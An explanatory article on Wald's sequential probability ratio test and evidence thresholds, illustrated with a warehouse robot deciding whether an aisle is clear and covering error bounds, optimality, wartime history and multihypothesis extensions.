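# Sequential probability ratio tests and evidence thresholds for agents that defer action under uncertainty

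## Why an agent might wait before it acts

A sequential test is a statistical procedure that doesn't fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester accepts a hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. The best-known sequential test is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed in 1943. It was first used in weapons testing and quality control, and medical researchers later adopted sequential methods for clinical trials. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or software built on a language model. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that can delay acting to learn more. An evidence threshold is the amount of evidence at which such an agent stops observing and acts.

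An imaginary warehouse robot has stopped at the entrance to an aisle and must judge whether the aisle is clear. Its one cheap sensor gives ten readings a second, red for an obstacle and green for none. Whether or not there is an obstacle, 80% of the readings are correct.

The simplest rule is to act on every reading, rolling on green and braking on red. The robot takes ten readings a second, and a fifth of them are wrong. If an obstacle is ahead, the robot has an 89% chance of getting at least one green reading within a second and rolling toward the obstacle.

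A more careful designer might fix the number of readings at eleven and have the robot go with the majority. This lowers the error rate to 1.2%. But the robot takes eleven readings every time, even when the first six are all green and the last five cannot change the result.

Alternatively, the number of readings can depend on their results. The robot tracks how far one color is ahead of the other and stops as soon as the lead reaches three.

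| Rule | Readings taken | Chance of a wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on each reading | 1 | 20% |
| Majority of eleven | 11 | 1.2% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.8 on average | 1.5% |

These figures follow from the one-in-five error rate. A majority of nine readings would still be wrong 2.0% of the time, so the fixed rule needs about twice as many readings for similar accuracy. The number of readings the robot takes varies a good deal from run to run. It finishes after three readings in just over half of all runs, but in about one run in forty it is still undecided after eleven, and the fixed rule would have been faster.

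### Evidence as a running total

The robot is choosing between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence overturns it, is that the aisle is clear, and the alternative is that there is an obstacle. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed readings if that hypothesis is true. Suppose the readings were red, green, red, red, red. If there is an obstacle, this sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.082. If the aisle is clear, it has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.0013. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 64, so the readings are 64 times as probable with an obstacle as without one.

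Each red reading multiplies the ratio by four and each green one divides it by four, so the robot needs to remember only the lead. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-likelihood ratio, called "the evidence" from here on, rises by a fixed step for each red reading and falls by the same step for each green one. Requiring a lead of three therefore sets a threshold on the evidence.

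Multiplying in this way assumes that the readings are independent given the true state of the aisle. A smear on the lens violates this assumption. If the smear turns every reading red, the total reaches the threshold after three readings, in three tenths of a second, even though the second and third added no information to the first.

What the robot should believe also depends on the prior, which is the probability of an obstacle before any reading. The posterior is the probability after the readings, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If one aisle in ten has an obstacle, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 64 raises them to about 7 to 1, an 88% chance of an obstacle. If one aisle in a hundred has an obstacle, the same five readings raise the chance to only 39%, so the aisle is probably clear even though the robot has crossed its threshold.

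So one might want to control the posterior, or how often the procedure goes wrong in each state of the world. Statisticians measure the second with two error rates. Alpha is the probability of a false alarm, which is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true (here, reporting an obstacle in a clear aisle). Beta is the probability of a miss, which is accepting the null hypothesis when it is false (driving into the obstacle). *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online economics course, quotes Wald interpreting both as long-run frequencies. For the robot that stops at a lead of three, each rate is 1 in 65, or about 15 needless halts in a thousand clear aisles and about 15 collisions in a thousand obstructed ones.

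Wald noted that with a fixed number of readings, a designer cannot make both error rates as small as they like. Suppose the designer fears collisions and has the robot drive on only after eight green readings out of eleven, instead of six. Misses fall from 1.2% to about 0.02%, but false alarms rise to 16%. More readings can lower both rates, and a sequential rule takes them only in runs where the evidence so far is inconclusive.

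The stopping time is the number of readings the robot takes before it stops. *Sequential analysis*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, treats the dependence of this number on the results obtained along the way as the defining feature of the field. The choice to stop after the fifth reading may depend only on the first five readings. The robot can therefore follow the rule "stop at a lead of three", but not "stop just before the next wrong reading", because that would require knowing the future.

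### Why one confident reading is not enough

Many machine-learning systems attach a confidence score to each output. A cut-off on that score differs from an evidence threshold because it applies to one output at a time rather than to accumulated evidence. Suppose the robot has a camera and a classifier, a program trained to estimate from a single image the probability that the aisle is clear. The robot drives off at the first image that scores above 0.95, however low the earlier images scored.

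That robot waits without accumulating evidence, because it discards every image that scores below 0.95. If an obstacle is in the aisle and each image independently has a 1-in-50 chance of scoring above 0.95 for "clear" because of the lighting, the chance of at least one such error in fifty images is 64%. A single error would be enough for the robot to move, even if the other forty-nine images pointed to an obstacle. Waiting longer therefore makes the robot more dangerous, since every further image is another chance for an error. The rule can also keep the robot waiting when it has enough evidence to move. Twenty independent images that each score 0.80 for "clear" would together leave almost no doubt that the aisle is clear, but the robot would stay put because none of them reached 0.95.

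A cut-off on the score is a threshold on accumulated evidence, shifted by the prior, if the score is a posterior that includes every reading so far. Even then, it controls something different from alpha and beta. In the red and green sensor example, suppose one aisle in ten has an obstacle and the robot commits once it is 95% sure either way. It needs a lead of four reds to report an obstacle, but a single green is enough to send it forward, because the prior already favored a clear aisle. Of the aisles it enters, 97% are clear, which meets the 95% target. But when there is an obstacle, the robot drives into it a quarter of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a collision is than a delay.

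### Waiting, abstaining and handing over

Here, to defer means to put off committing to an action. An agent can do this in several ways, with quite different consequences.

The robot can wait for another reading. This is the only kind of deferral in Wald's (1945) definition in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which allows three choices: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or continue the experiment with an additional observation. The robot keeps its running total of evidence and still expects to answer the question. Waiting helps only if the next reading adds new information. It doesn't if the lens is smeared, and the robot may be blocking a forklift while it waits.

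The robot can also abstain permanently by cancelling the delivery or taking another route, without ever determining whether the aisle was clear. Abstaining improves the error rate among the remaining decisions, but a robot could avoid all errors by abstaining every time, and it would then deliver nothing. Any report of an abstaining agent's error rate should therefore include the share of cases it decided.

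The robot can also pass the decision to a human operator or a stronger model. The quality of the decision then depends on how well the recipient handles cases that were hard for the robot. A person standing in the aisle will probably do better than the robot, but a remote operator looking through the same smeared lens may not.

An agent can combine waiting with other options, for instance by calling the operator if it hasn't reached a threshold by a deadline. Wald's error rates don't automatically apply to such a combination, because they assume that the agent keeps observing until it reaches one of its thresholds, and they don't account for the operator's judgment.

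### Two wartime origins

Statisticians had been working towards the idea before Wald. In 1929, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published a double sampling scheme for telling good batches of manufactured goods from bad ones. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Sequential Analysis*, inspectors always took a first sample and took a second only if the first was equivocal. Walter Bartky extended the scheme to many stages in 1943.

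The general theory came from the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia that advised the American military. The group began in the summer of 1942, when Warren Weaver, a mathematician helping to direct war research, asked the statistician Harold Hotelling to recruit people who could make some difficult papers on combat theory usable. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that Hotelling suggested two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz. Wallis became the group's director of research, and the economist Milton Friedman joined in 1943.

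Friedman later described the problem that led to sequential testing, in an account reprinted by QuantEcon. The Navy wants to compare two designs of projectile, A and B, by firing them in pairs and scoring which does better. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, say at 1,000, and to judge A superior if it won more than, say, 53% of them and B superior if A won fewer than 47%. Any result in between supports neither design. This is abstention in the sense above, because the test ends without a winner, whereas a sequential test would continue after a middling result. If the designs are equally good, the standard procedure will still pick a winner by chance about one time in twenty.

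A Navy captain, Garret L. Schuyler, objected that this was wasteful. A seasoned ordnance officer watching the trial would often see within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that it wasn't worth finishing. Schuyler wanted a mechanical rule that would do the same. Wallis described what followed in a 1950 letter, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). (That article calls the officer a general; Friedman's account names him and calls him a captain.) Wallis thought one might deliberately choose a test that would be worse than the classical one if it ran to the full sample, provided it stopped early often enough to more than make up for it.

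Wallis and Friedman made some progress on the problem, then decided to give it to someone with more mathematics. Friedman thought the idea might be bigger than any either of them would have again. Wald was unenthusiastic at first. He phoned the next day to say that the idea was logical, but he suspected sequential tests would be less powerful than existing ones, meaning less likely to detect a real difference. A day later he phoned again to say that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to construct one.

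Wald's report to the military is dated September 1943, and two papers for the public followed in 1945. Wald (1945) described the method in one of them, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, as continuing to accumulate cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose. The title refers to actions rather than hypotheses, which is close to the robot's situation. In *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wojton, Medlin and colleagues found that recent testing at the US Department of Defense had underused the method.

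Alan Turing had secretly developed much the same method by 1941, while breaking German naval codes in England. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant that year, gives a first-hand account in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) and counts Turing among the independent inventors of sequential analysis. To work out which enciphered messages belonged together, the codebreakers scored each piece of evidence by the logarithm of what Turing called the factor in favor of a hypothesis, which is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of that hypothesis. When both hypotheses are fully specified, as they are for the robot, this factor is the likelihood ratio.

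Turing also gave the scores a unit, the ban, which is a factor of ten. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, by analogy with the decibel. The ban is named after Banbury, the town where printers produced the tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. Good thought the smallest change in evidence that a person can feel directly is about one deciban or half a deciban. Each of the robot's readings adds 6 decibans, so a lead of three is 18 decibans.

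Turing judged the procedure before running it by calculating how much evidence to expect from it. Each of the robot's readings contributes 6 decibans towards the truth 80% of the time and 6 away from it 20% of the time, for an average of 3.6 towards it. At that rate, reaching the 18-deciban threshold takes five readings, close to the exact average of 4.8. Good warns from experience that the spread around such averages was disconcertingly large.

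Turing also noticed that the factor against a true hypothesis averages exactly one. If the aisle is clear, a reading multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 4 with probability 0.2 and by 1/4 with probability 0.8, so the average factor is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The factor in favor of a false hypothesis can rise by luck, but it does not grow on average. The same identity appears in a 1944 paper by Wald, and Good says that Wald found useful applications for it that Turing had not anticipated.

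## Wald's test between two hypotheses

The warehouse robot stopped at a lead of three, but we have not yet explained why the threshold was three rather than two or five. Wald found a way to calculate the threshold from the error rates a designer can accept.

Wald's test applies when both hypotheses are fully specified, meaning that each assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. The probability of observation x is f0(x) under the null hypothesis and f1(x) under the alternative. For a continuous measurement, such as a distance, f0 and f1 are probability densities instead. The designer chooses two limits for the likelihood ratio, A below one and B above one. The SPRT then runs as follows.

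1. Set the evidence to zero.
2. Take one observation x and add log(f1(x)/f0(x)) to the evidence.
3. If the evidence is at least log B, stop and accept the alternative. If it is at most log A, stop and accept the null hypothesis. Otherwise go back to step 2.

That is the complete algorithm in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It is harder to choose A and B and to know what they guarantee.

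Suppose the robot now has a worse sensor, which is right 70% of the time, and the designer wants alpha and beta to be 5% each. A red reading is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable with an obstacle as without one. Each red reading therefore adds ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 to the evidence, and each green reading subtracts the same amount.

### Error bounds and thresholds

Imagine a list of every sequence of readings that makes the robot stop and report an obstacle. The robot stops there only because the likelihood ratio has reached B, so each sequence on the list is at least B times as probable with an obstacle as without one. Now add up the probabilities of all the sequences on the list. In a clear aisle, the total is the chance of a false alarm, alpha. In an obstructed aisle, it is the chance of correctly reporting the obstacle, 1 − beta. What holds for each sequence also holds for the totals, so

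1 − beta ≥ B × alpha.

The list of sequences that end in "clear" gives the matching inequality for misses:

beta ≤ A × (1 − alpha).

Statisticians call this a change of measure. The designer bounds how often the test reports an obstruction in clear aisles by taking how often it reports one in obstructed aisles and dividing by B. Lehmann (2012) derives the bounds this way in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*. MIT lecture notes, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), add the simpler and slightly weaker bounds that alpha is at most 1/B and beta is at most A.

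The bound on false alarms holds even without a lower threshold. Suppose a robot watches a clear aisle forever and would report an obstacle as soon as the likelihood ratio reached 20. The chance that it ever does so is at most 5%, even if it checks its evidence after every reading.

To get from error rates to thresholds, Wald treated the two inequalities as equalities and solved them for A and B. In terms of the evidence, the test stops at

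log((1 − beta)/alpha) above and log(beta/(1 − alpha)) below.

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are log 19 and −log 19, or about 2.94 and −2.94.

These thresholds are approximate, but the error rates they produce have exact bounds. Lehmann shows that the actual false-alarm rate is at most alpha/(1 − beta), the actual miss rate is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. For the robot, neither rate can exceed 5.3% and their sum cannot exceed 10%, so if one is slightly above its target, the other must be below. To guarantee that neither rate exceeds its target, a designer can set B to 1/alpha and A to beta, which moves the robot's thresholds only from log 19 to log 20.

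### Overshoot

The approximation assumes that the evidence lands exactly on a threshold, but it usually overshoots. The robot's evidence moves in steps of 0.847, so a lead of three gives 2.54, which is below the threshold, and a lead of four gives 3.39. The robot therefore stops at a lead of four, with an overshoot of 0.45.

The error rates in this example can be calculated exactly because every run ends with a lead of exactly four, where the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or 29.6. Replacing B with that number and A with its reciprocal turns the inequalities into equalities. Both error rates are then 1/(1 + 29.6), or 3.3%, which is lower than the 5% the designer asked for.

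The stricter test requires more readings. Lehmann gives an example with exact figures, a test to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 17%, with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%.

| | Alpha | Beta | Mean observations, null true | Mean observations, alternative true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald's thresholds | 3.1% | 9.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Thresholds found by trial and error | 4.6% | 9.7% | 30.5 | 26.1 |
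| Fixed number of observations | 5% | 10% | 57 | 57 |

Here overshoot adds about four observations when the alternative is true and about one when the null hypothesis is true. The test with Wald's thresholds still takes little more than half as many observations as the fixed-sample test.

Lehmann expects the waste to be moderate because overshoot cannot build up. Just before the last observation the evidence was still short of the threshold, so the whole excess comes from one observation. But one observation can sometimes carry a great deal of evidence. In 1970 the statistician Gary Lorden found a general limit on the mean overshoot, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes in a survey of his work. The limit applies to a running total of independent steps that rises on average. If each step is squared, with downward steps counted as zero, the mean overshoot is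 at most the average of these squares divided by the mean step, however high the threshold is. For the robot the limit is 1.48, which is useless because its evidence can never overshoot by more than one step of 0.847. The result is useful for sensors whose readings have no such maximum.

Overshoot disappears if the evidence changes continuously, as in some models where the agent observes a signal without interruption. The evidence then reaches the threshold exactly, so Wald's formulas for the error rates are exact.

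### How many readings the test needs

The length of a run depends on how much evidence a typical reading provides. With an obstacle ahead, 70% of readings add 0.847 and 30% subtract it, for an average gain of 0.339. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, which is the mean of log(f1(x)/f0(x)) when the alternative is true. It is zero only if both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, in which case observations cannot distinguish them. When the null hypothesis is true, the evidence falls on average at a rate equal to the divergence with the hypotheses swapped. The two rates are the same for this sensor, but they can differ.

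Turing's kind of estimate, the evidence required divided by the average gain, gives ten readings here (3.39/0.339). Wald's identity makes the estimate precise:

mean evidence at the stopping time = mean evidence per reading × mean number of readings.

The mean total evidence equals the average evidence per reading multiplied by the mean number of readings. This is obvious when the number of readings is fixed, but it also holds in a sequential test, where the readings determine when the test stops and the ones taken just before stopping are far from typical. (The last reading before the robot reports an obstacle is always red.) Whether the robot takes a fifth reading depends only on the first four, so the fifth reading, if taken, has the same average evidence as any other reading. The same reasoning applies to every reading. The mean total is therefore the average evidence per reading multiplied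 by the sum of the chances of taking a first reading, a second, and so on, and that sum is the mean number of readings. The proof requires the readings to be independent with the same average, and the mean number of readings to be finite.

With an obstacle ahead, the robot stops taking readings at a log-likelihood ratio of 3.39 in 96.7% of runs and at −3.39 in the other 3.3%. The mean ratio at stopping is therefore 3.17. Dividing this by 0.339, the mean change per reading, gives an average of 9.3 readings. The average is the same in a clear aisle.

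Wald's own approximation puts the thresholds in place of the actual stopping values. When the alternative is true, it reads

mean number ≈ [(1 − beta) × log((1 − beta)/alpha) + beta × log(beta/(1 − alpha))] / divergence.

For the robot, this formula gives 7.8 readings, which is 1.5 too few because it leaves out the overshoot. In Lehmann's example, it gives 30 instead of the exact 31.4 when the null hypothesis is true, and 25 instead of 30.0 when the alternative is true.

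A majority vote needs 19 readings to get the error rate down to 3.3%, about twice as many as the sequential test takes on average. The designer asked only for 5%, and a majority vote of 15 readings nearly meets that, with an error rate of 5.001%. The sequential test can be relaxed to exactly 5% by having the robot choose at random before each run, requiring a lead of three 43% of the time and a lead of four otherwise. It then takes 8.1 readings on average, slightly more than half of 15. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the average reduction in readings is 50% or more in many cases.

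The divergence also determines how many more readings greater accuracy requires. When the error rates are small, cutting them by a factor of ten raises the threshold by about log 10, or 2.3. At 0.339 per reading, the robot needs about seven more readings to reach it.

### No other test is shorter on average

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other rule does better than Wald's test, including one that demands a large lead early on and a smaller one later. Statisticians had already conjectured this result.

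According to the theorem, an SPRT's expected number of observations is no larger than that of any other test of the same two hypotheses whose false-alarm and miss rates are both no higher than the SPRT's actual rates. This holds both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is true. The other test can use a fixed number of observations, thresholds that change over time, or any other rule that doesn't depend on future observations. The observations must be independent and all come from the same distribution, which must be one of the two that the hypotheses specify. Wald and Wolfowitz also assumed that the other test's expected number of observations exists.

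The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. It means that another test cannot be faster on average in obstructed aisles, even by taking longer in clear ones, unless it makes more errors.

The comparison uses the error rates that the SPRT achieves, which may not be the ones the designer requested. Requiring a lead of four is the fastest way to keep both error rates at or below 3.3%, but not the fastest way to keep them at or below 5%, since the random choice between three and four does that with 8.1 readings instead of 9.3. The theorem also covers only the average number of readings, so another test may well finish sooner in a particular run.

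Wald and Wolfowitz proved the theorem by assigning losses to errors and readings. Suppose a false alarm carries one loss, a miss another, and each reading a small one, and that the aisle is clear with some prior probability. If the robot stops now, it will choose the verdict with the lower expected loss. The graph of this expected loss against the probability that the aisle is clear is shaped like a tent. It is zero at both ends, where the robot is certain, and highest in between.

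Now suppose the robot takes at least one more reading and then follows the best plan from there. For any one plan, the expected cost is a straight line when plotted against the same probability. The best plan's expected cost at each point is the lowest of these lines, which makes a concave curve. At both ends this curve is above the tent, because a robot that is already certain would add the cost of a reading it didn't need. So if the curve is below the tent anywhere, it is below it over a single interval in the middle. The robot should take another reading when its probability lies inside that interval and stop when it lies outside.

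After that reading, the robot faces the same problem again, except that the posterior has replaced the prior. It can't recover the fee, and its options for future readings are the same as before, so the same interval applies after every reading. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so continuing while the posterior is inside a fixed interval means continuing while the likelihood ratio is between two fixed limits. The rule with the lowest expected cost is therefore an SPRT.

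The theorem's statement doesn't involve costs, so the proof has to eliminate them. Lehmann shows that for any SPRT and any prior, there are costs under which that SPRT has the lowest expected total cost. Under those costs, a rival rule with error rates no higher than the SPRT's has an expected cost from errors that is also no higher. Since its expected total cost is at least as high, its expected cost from readings must be at least as high too, averaged over clear and obstructed aisles in proportion to the prior. Because this holds for every prior, letting the prior probability of a clear aisle approach one gives the result for clear aisles, and letting it approach zero gives the result for obstructed ones. The costs here are chosen only for the proof, and setting a threshold from real costs is a separate problem.

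The last step requires the rival's expected length to be finite. If a rival took infinitely many readings on average in obstructed aisles, its combined average would be infinite for every prior, and we could conclude nothing about clear aisles from the comparison. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proves the theorem without this restriction. He also found a gap in the original proof, which needed to show that the optimal rule always stops eventually. That would follow from the rule being an SPRT, but Wald and Wolfowitz had shown it was an SPRT by assuming it was optimal. Skibinsky's proof avoids this circularity, and the theorem stands.

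### Long runs

The number of readings varies widely around its mean of 9.3. About a quarter of the robot's runs end after four readings, the fewest possible, and more than half end within eight. But about one run in fourteen needs more than the 19 readings used by the majority vote. One in a hundred needs more than 30, and about one in five hundred more than 40.

The SPRT sets no limit on the number of readings. For independent readings, *The sequential probability ratio test* proves that the chance of a run being unfinished shrinks at least geometrically with the number of readings. A run is therefore certain to end eventually, but no fixed number of readings guarantees that it will have ended. Of the robot's runs that are still undecided after a long wait, about 72% will still be undecided two readings later. A robot that is undecided after thirty readings needs about seven more on average,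 as does one that is undecided after forty. If the robot must answer within two seconds, it needs a deadline, which changes the error rates.

### When the truth lies between the hypotheses

So far every obstacle has produced red readings 70% of the time. In a real warehouse, a large crate nearby might produce them 90% of the time and a thin pole 60%. The designer would then want to control the errors over a range of red rates, such as every rate up to 30% for clear aisles and every rate of 70% or more for obstructed ones.

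For a sensor like this, the SPRT designed for 30% against 70% is enough. The more often the sensor shows red, the more likely the robot is to report an obstacle, so its error rates are highest at the edges of the two ranges. Lehmann proves this for a broad class of models in which a larger value of some measurement always favors the alternative. With the crate, the robot still stops at a lead of four, but takes only five readings on average and misses about one crate in 6,500.

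The thin pole falls between the ranges, where the designer has no guarantee. The robot misses it 16% of the time and takes 13.4 readings on average. Wald had a general method for calculating how an SPRT behaves when neither hypothesis is true. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* cites a memorandum he wrote on it for the Statistical Research Group in April 1944.

The test is slowest when the readings favor neither side. Suppose a strip of plastic hanging in the aisle makes the sensor show red exactly half the time. The evidence then has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a threshold only by chance. If the robot requires a lead of k, this takes k² readings on average.

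| Lead required | Error rate | Mean readings if 30% or 70% are red | Majority vote needed for that error rate | Mean readings if 50% are red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 19 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.26% | 17.4 | 45 | 49 |

At a lead of four, the sequential test is still quicker than the majority vote, even in front of the plastic strip. At a lead of seven, it is slower there, averaging 49 readings while the majority vote always takes 45. Lehmann gives a similar case, testing a 40% rate against a 60% rate with both errors at 0.5%. The fixed test needs 160 observations, while the SPRT averages 170 when the true rate is 50%.

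This does not contradict the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, which covers only the two rates named in the hypotheses. It is still a weakness, because the robot spends the most time on the aisles that are hardest to classify, and in some applications it hardly matters how those aisles are classified.

In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest worst-case expected length over all possible rates while keeping the required error probabilities at the two hypothesized rates. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that nobody has found an exactly optimal test for the Kiefer-Weiss problem, as it is now known. In 1976, Lorden found a simple test that comes very close to optimal.

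His test, the 2-SPRT, adds a third hypothesis between the other two. For the robot, this could be that half the readings are red. The robot keeps one running total of the evidence for the middle hypothesis over "clear" and another of the evidence for it over "obstacle". It stops as soon as either total reaches its threshold, accepting "obstacle" if the first total did and "clear" if the second did. It never accepts the middle hypothesis. If each threshold is log(1/0.05), or 3.0, both error rates are at most 5%.

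A red reading adds 0.51 to the total against "clear" and subtracts 0.34 from the total against "obstacle". A green reading does the reverse. Each reading raises the sum of the two totals by 0.17, so at least one total must reach 3.0 by the 35th reading, and the robot cannot stay undecided indefinitely in front of the plastic strip. An ordinary SPRT has no such limit, because its single total can rise and fall forever without reaching a threshold.

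Lorden compared his 2-SPRT with the best possible test for a chosen middle value, which can be computed when the measurements are normally distributed. The 2-SPRT was over 99% efficient in every case he tried. However, when one of the two original hypotheses is true, it can't be faster on average than an equally accurate SPRT.

### What independence is needed for

The robot can multiply the ratios of single readings only if the readings are independent, but the error bounds don't require independence. Their proof compares the probability of a whole sequence under one hypothesis with its probability under the other, and this works regardless of how the readings depend on each other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics says that the bounds still hold for dependent observations, but the formulas for the test's average length do not.

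The reports can be dependent, but the robot has to use the correct likelihood ratio for the whole sequence. Suppose the sensor refreshes only five times a second but reports ten times a second, so every reading appears twice. A robot that treats all the reports as independent uses the wrong ratio. It stops at a lead of four reports, which is a lead of only two distinct readings, and its error rate is 15.5%, three times what the designer asked for. A robot that knows about the copies counts each pair once, and its error rate is 3.3% as before. It needs about 18 reports on average instead of nine, because half of them are copies.

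Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, write that Wald assumed independent, identically distributed observations only to guarantee that the test would end and to make the ratio easier to calculate. They are right that the error bounds don't need this assumption, so researchers can hope to use the test on video, where neighboring frames are very similar, if they can learn the ratio from data. But without the assumption, the test may not end. If a smear covers the lens after the third reading and every later reading is red whatever is in the aisle, the correct likelihood ratio stops changing. The robot then stays within its error bounds but may wait forever.

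The optimality theorem relies much more heavily on independence. Its proof assumed that the robot faces the same problem after each reading, with only the posterior changed. When readings are dependent, past readings also affect how informative the next one will be. A robot that has good reason to suspect a smeared lens should perhaps stop sooner than one with the same evidence and a clean lens, because its future readings will be less informative. Two fixed thresholds can't adjust for this, so a rule that takes the state of the lens into account may be faster.

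A weaker optimality result holds for dependent observations. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 1981 proof by Tze Leung Lai that applies when the average evidence per observation converges to a constant quickly enough. In that case, the ratio of the SPRT's expected length to the shortest possible expected length approaches one as the required error rates approach zero. The theorem does not bound the difference between the two lengths at an error rate of 5%.

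## Tests among more than two hypotheses

So far the robot has chosen between driving on and stopping. Now suppose it should drive on if the aisle is clear, go around if there is a crate, and wait if there is a person. A new sensor labels each reading "clear", "crate" or "person". The label is right 60% of the time, and each wrong label comes up 20% of the time.

A single running total with two thresholds can't test among more than two hypotheses. Suppose a robot must decide whether an aisle is clear, contains a crate, or contains a person, but tracks only the evidence for a crate over a clear aisle. A reading of "person" leaves this total unchanged because it has the same 20% chance whether the aisle contains a crate or is clear. The robot could get forty readings of "person" and three of "crate", and then report a crate.

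Running a separate SPRT for each pair of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either, because the three tests finish at different times and may give circular results, favoring "crate" over "clear", "clear" over "person" and "person" over "crate". Statisticians instead use a multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test (MSPRT). The name covers several extensions of Wald's test, all of which compare each hypothesis with all the others at the same time.

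### One running total for each hypothesis

The posterior of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. To write this with logarithms, give hypothesis i a score s_i, which is the log of its prior plus the log of its likelihood. With M hypotheses,

posterior of i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_M)].

Each hypothesis i has a score that starts at the log of its prior, and each independent reading x adds log f_i(x), the log of the reading's probability under that hypothesis. The function that turns these scores into probabilities is called softmax in machine learning, and some accumulators in reinforcement-learning agents use it. *Asymptotic Optimality Theory For Decentralized Sequential Multihypothesis Testing Problems* (Wang and Mei, 2010) uses an equivalent update without logarithms, which multiplies each posterior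 by the probability of the new reading under that hypothesis and divides by the total so that the posteriors sum to one.

If the robot's three hypotheses have the same prior, each starts with a weight of 1. A "crate" reading is three times as probable with a crate as with either alternative, so it triples the weight of the crate hypothesis relative to the other two. After three "crate" readings, one "person" reading and no "clear" readings, the weights are 27, 3 and 1, and the posterior for a crate is 27/31, or 0.87. One more "crate" reading raises it to 81/85, or 0.95.

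### When to stop

The posterior rule, which Baum and Veeravalli proposed in 1994, stops as soon as one hypothesis has a posterior probability above a chosen level and accepts that hypothesis. If the priors are right and the level is 95%, at most 5% of verdicts are wrong on average. As with two hypotheses, the error rate when a rare hypothesis is true can be much higher than this average. The designer can set a separate level for each hypothesis, as *Optimal Sequential Multi-class Diagnosis* (2015) does, to require more certainty before driving on than before waiting.

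The pairwise rule stops when the likelihood of one hypothesis exceeds that of every other by a required ratio. Two hypotheses can't both meet this condition, because each would need a higher likelihood than the other. The required ratio can differ from pair to pair, so the thresholds form a matrix, and the rule is also called the matrix SPRT. Armitage introduced this kind of test in 1950, and Lorden later studied it in depth. *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model* (2022) credits Armitage with proving that the test is certain to stop whichever of the listed hypotheses is true.

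For the robot, a likelihood ratio of at least 20 over each rival requires a lead of three readings, because a lead of two gives a ratio of only 3² = 9, while a lead of three gives 3³ = 27. The two rules often agree, but not always.

| Readings of "crate", "person", "clear" | Posterior for a crate | Posterior rule at 95% | Pairwise rule, ratio of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.87 | Continue | Continue |
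| 3, 0, 0 | 0.93 | Continue | Stop |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.93 | Continue | Stop |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.95 | Stop | Stop |

When all the required ratios are equal, the pairwise rule depends only on the strongest rival. The posterior rule adds up the weights of all the rivals, so two moderately plausible alternatives can keep the robot waiting when either alone would not. Here the posterior rule requires a lead of three over one rival and four over the other. On average it takes 9.2 readings and is wrong 3.9% of the time, while the pairwise rule takes 8.1 readings and is wrong 5.4% of the time.

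The error bound for the pairwise rule follows from the same change of measure as Wald's bound. If accepting "clear" requires a likelihood ratio of at least A over "person", then when a person is in the aisle, the robot accepts "clear" with probability at most 1/A. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (Tartakovsky, 2024) states this bound for every pair of hypotheses.

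Setting a separate threshold for each pair of hypotheses gives the designer finer control than a single error rate. Driving into a person is far worse than driving into a crate, so the designer might let the robot mistake a person for a clear path once in a thousand times, and a crate once in twenty. To accept "clear", the robot needs a lead of seven over "person" but only three over "crate". *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021), which estimates the ratios for many classes with a neural network, uses one threshold for all pairs for simplicity but notes that a full matrix may do better when some classes are rare.

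To bound the total chance of error, the designer has to add up the chances of each wrong choice. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) gives a bound of (M − 1)/T for M hypotheses when every pair has the same threshold T. With three hypotheses and a 5% limit, T must be 40, and the robot needs a lead of four. The bound is cautious, since a lead of three already brings the chance of error close to 5%. An agent with 101 possible actions would need a threshold of 2,000, which is fifty times as high, but the evidence required, measured as the natural logarithm of the threshold, rises only from 3.7 to 7.6.

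### The nearest rival sets the pace

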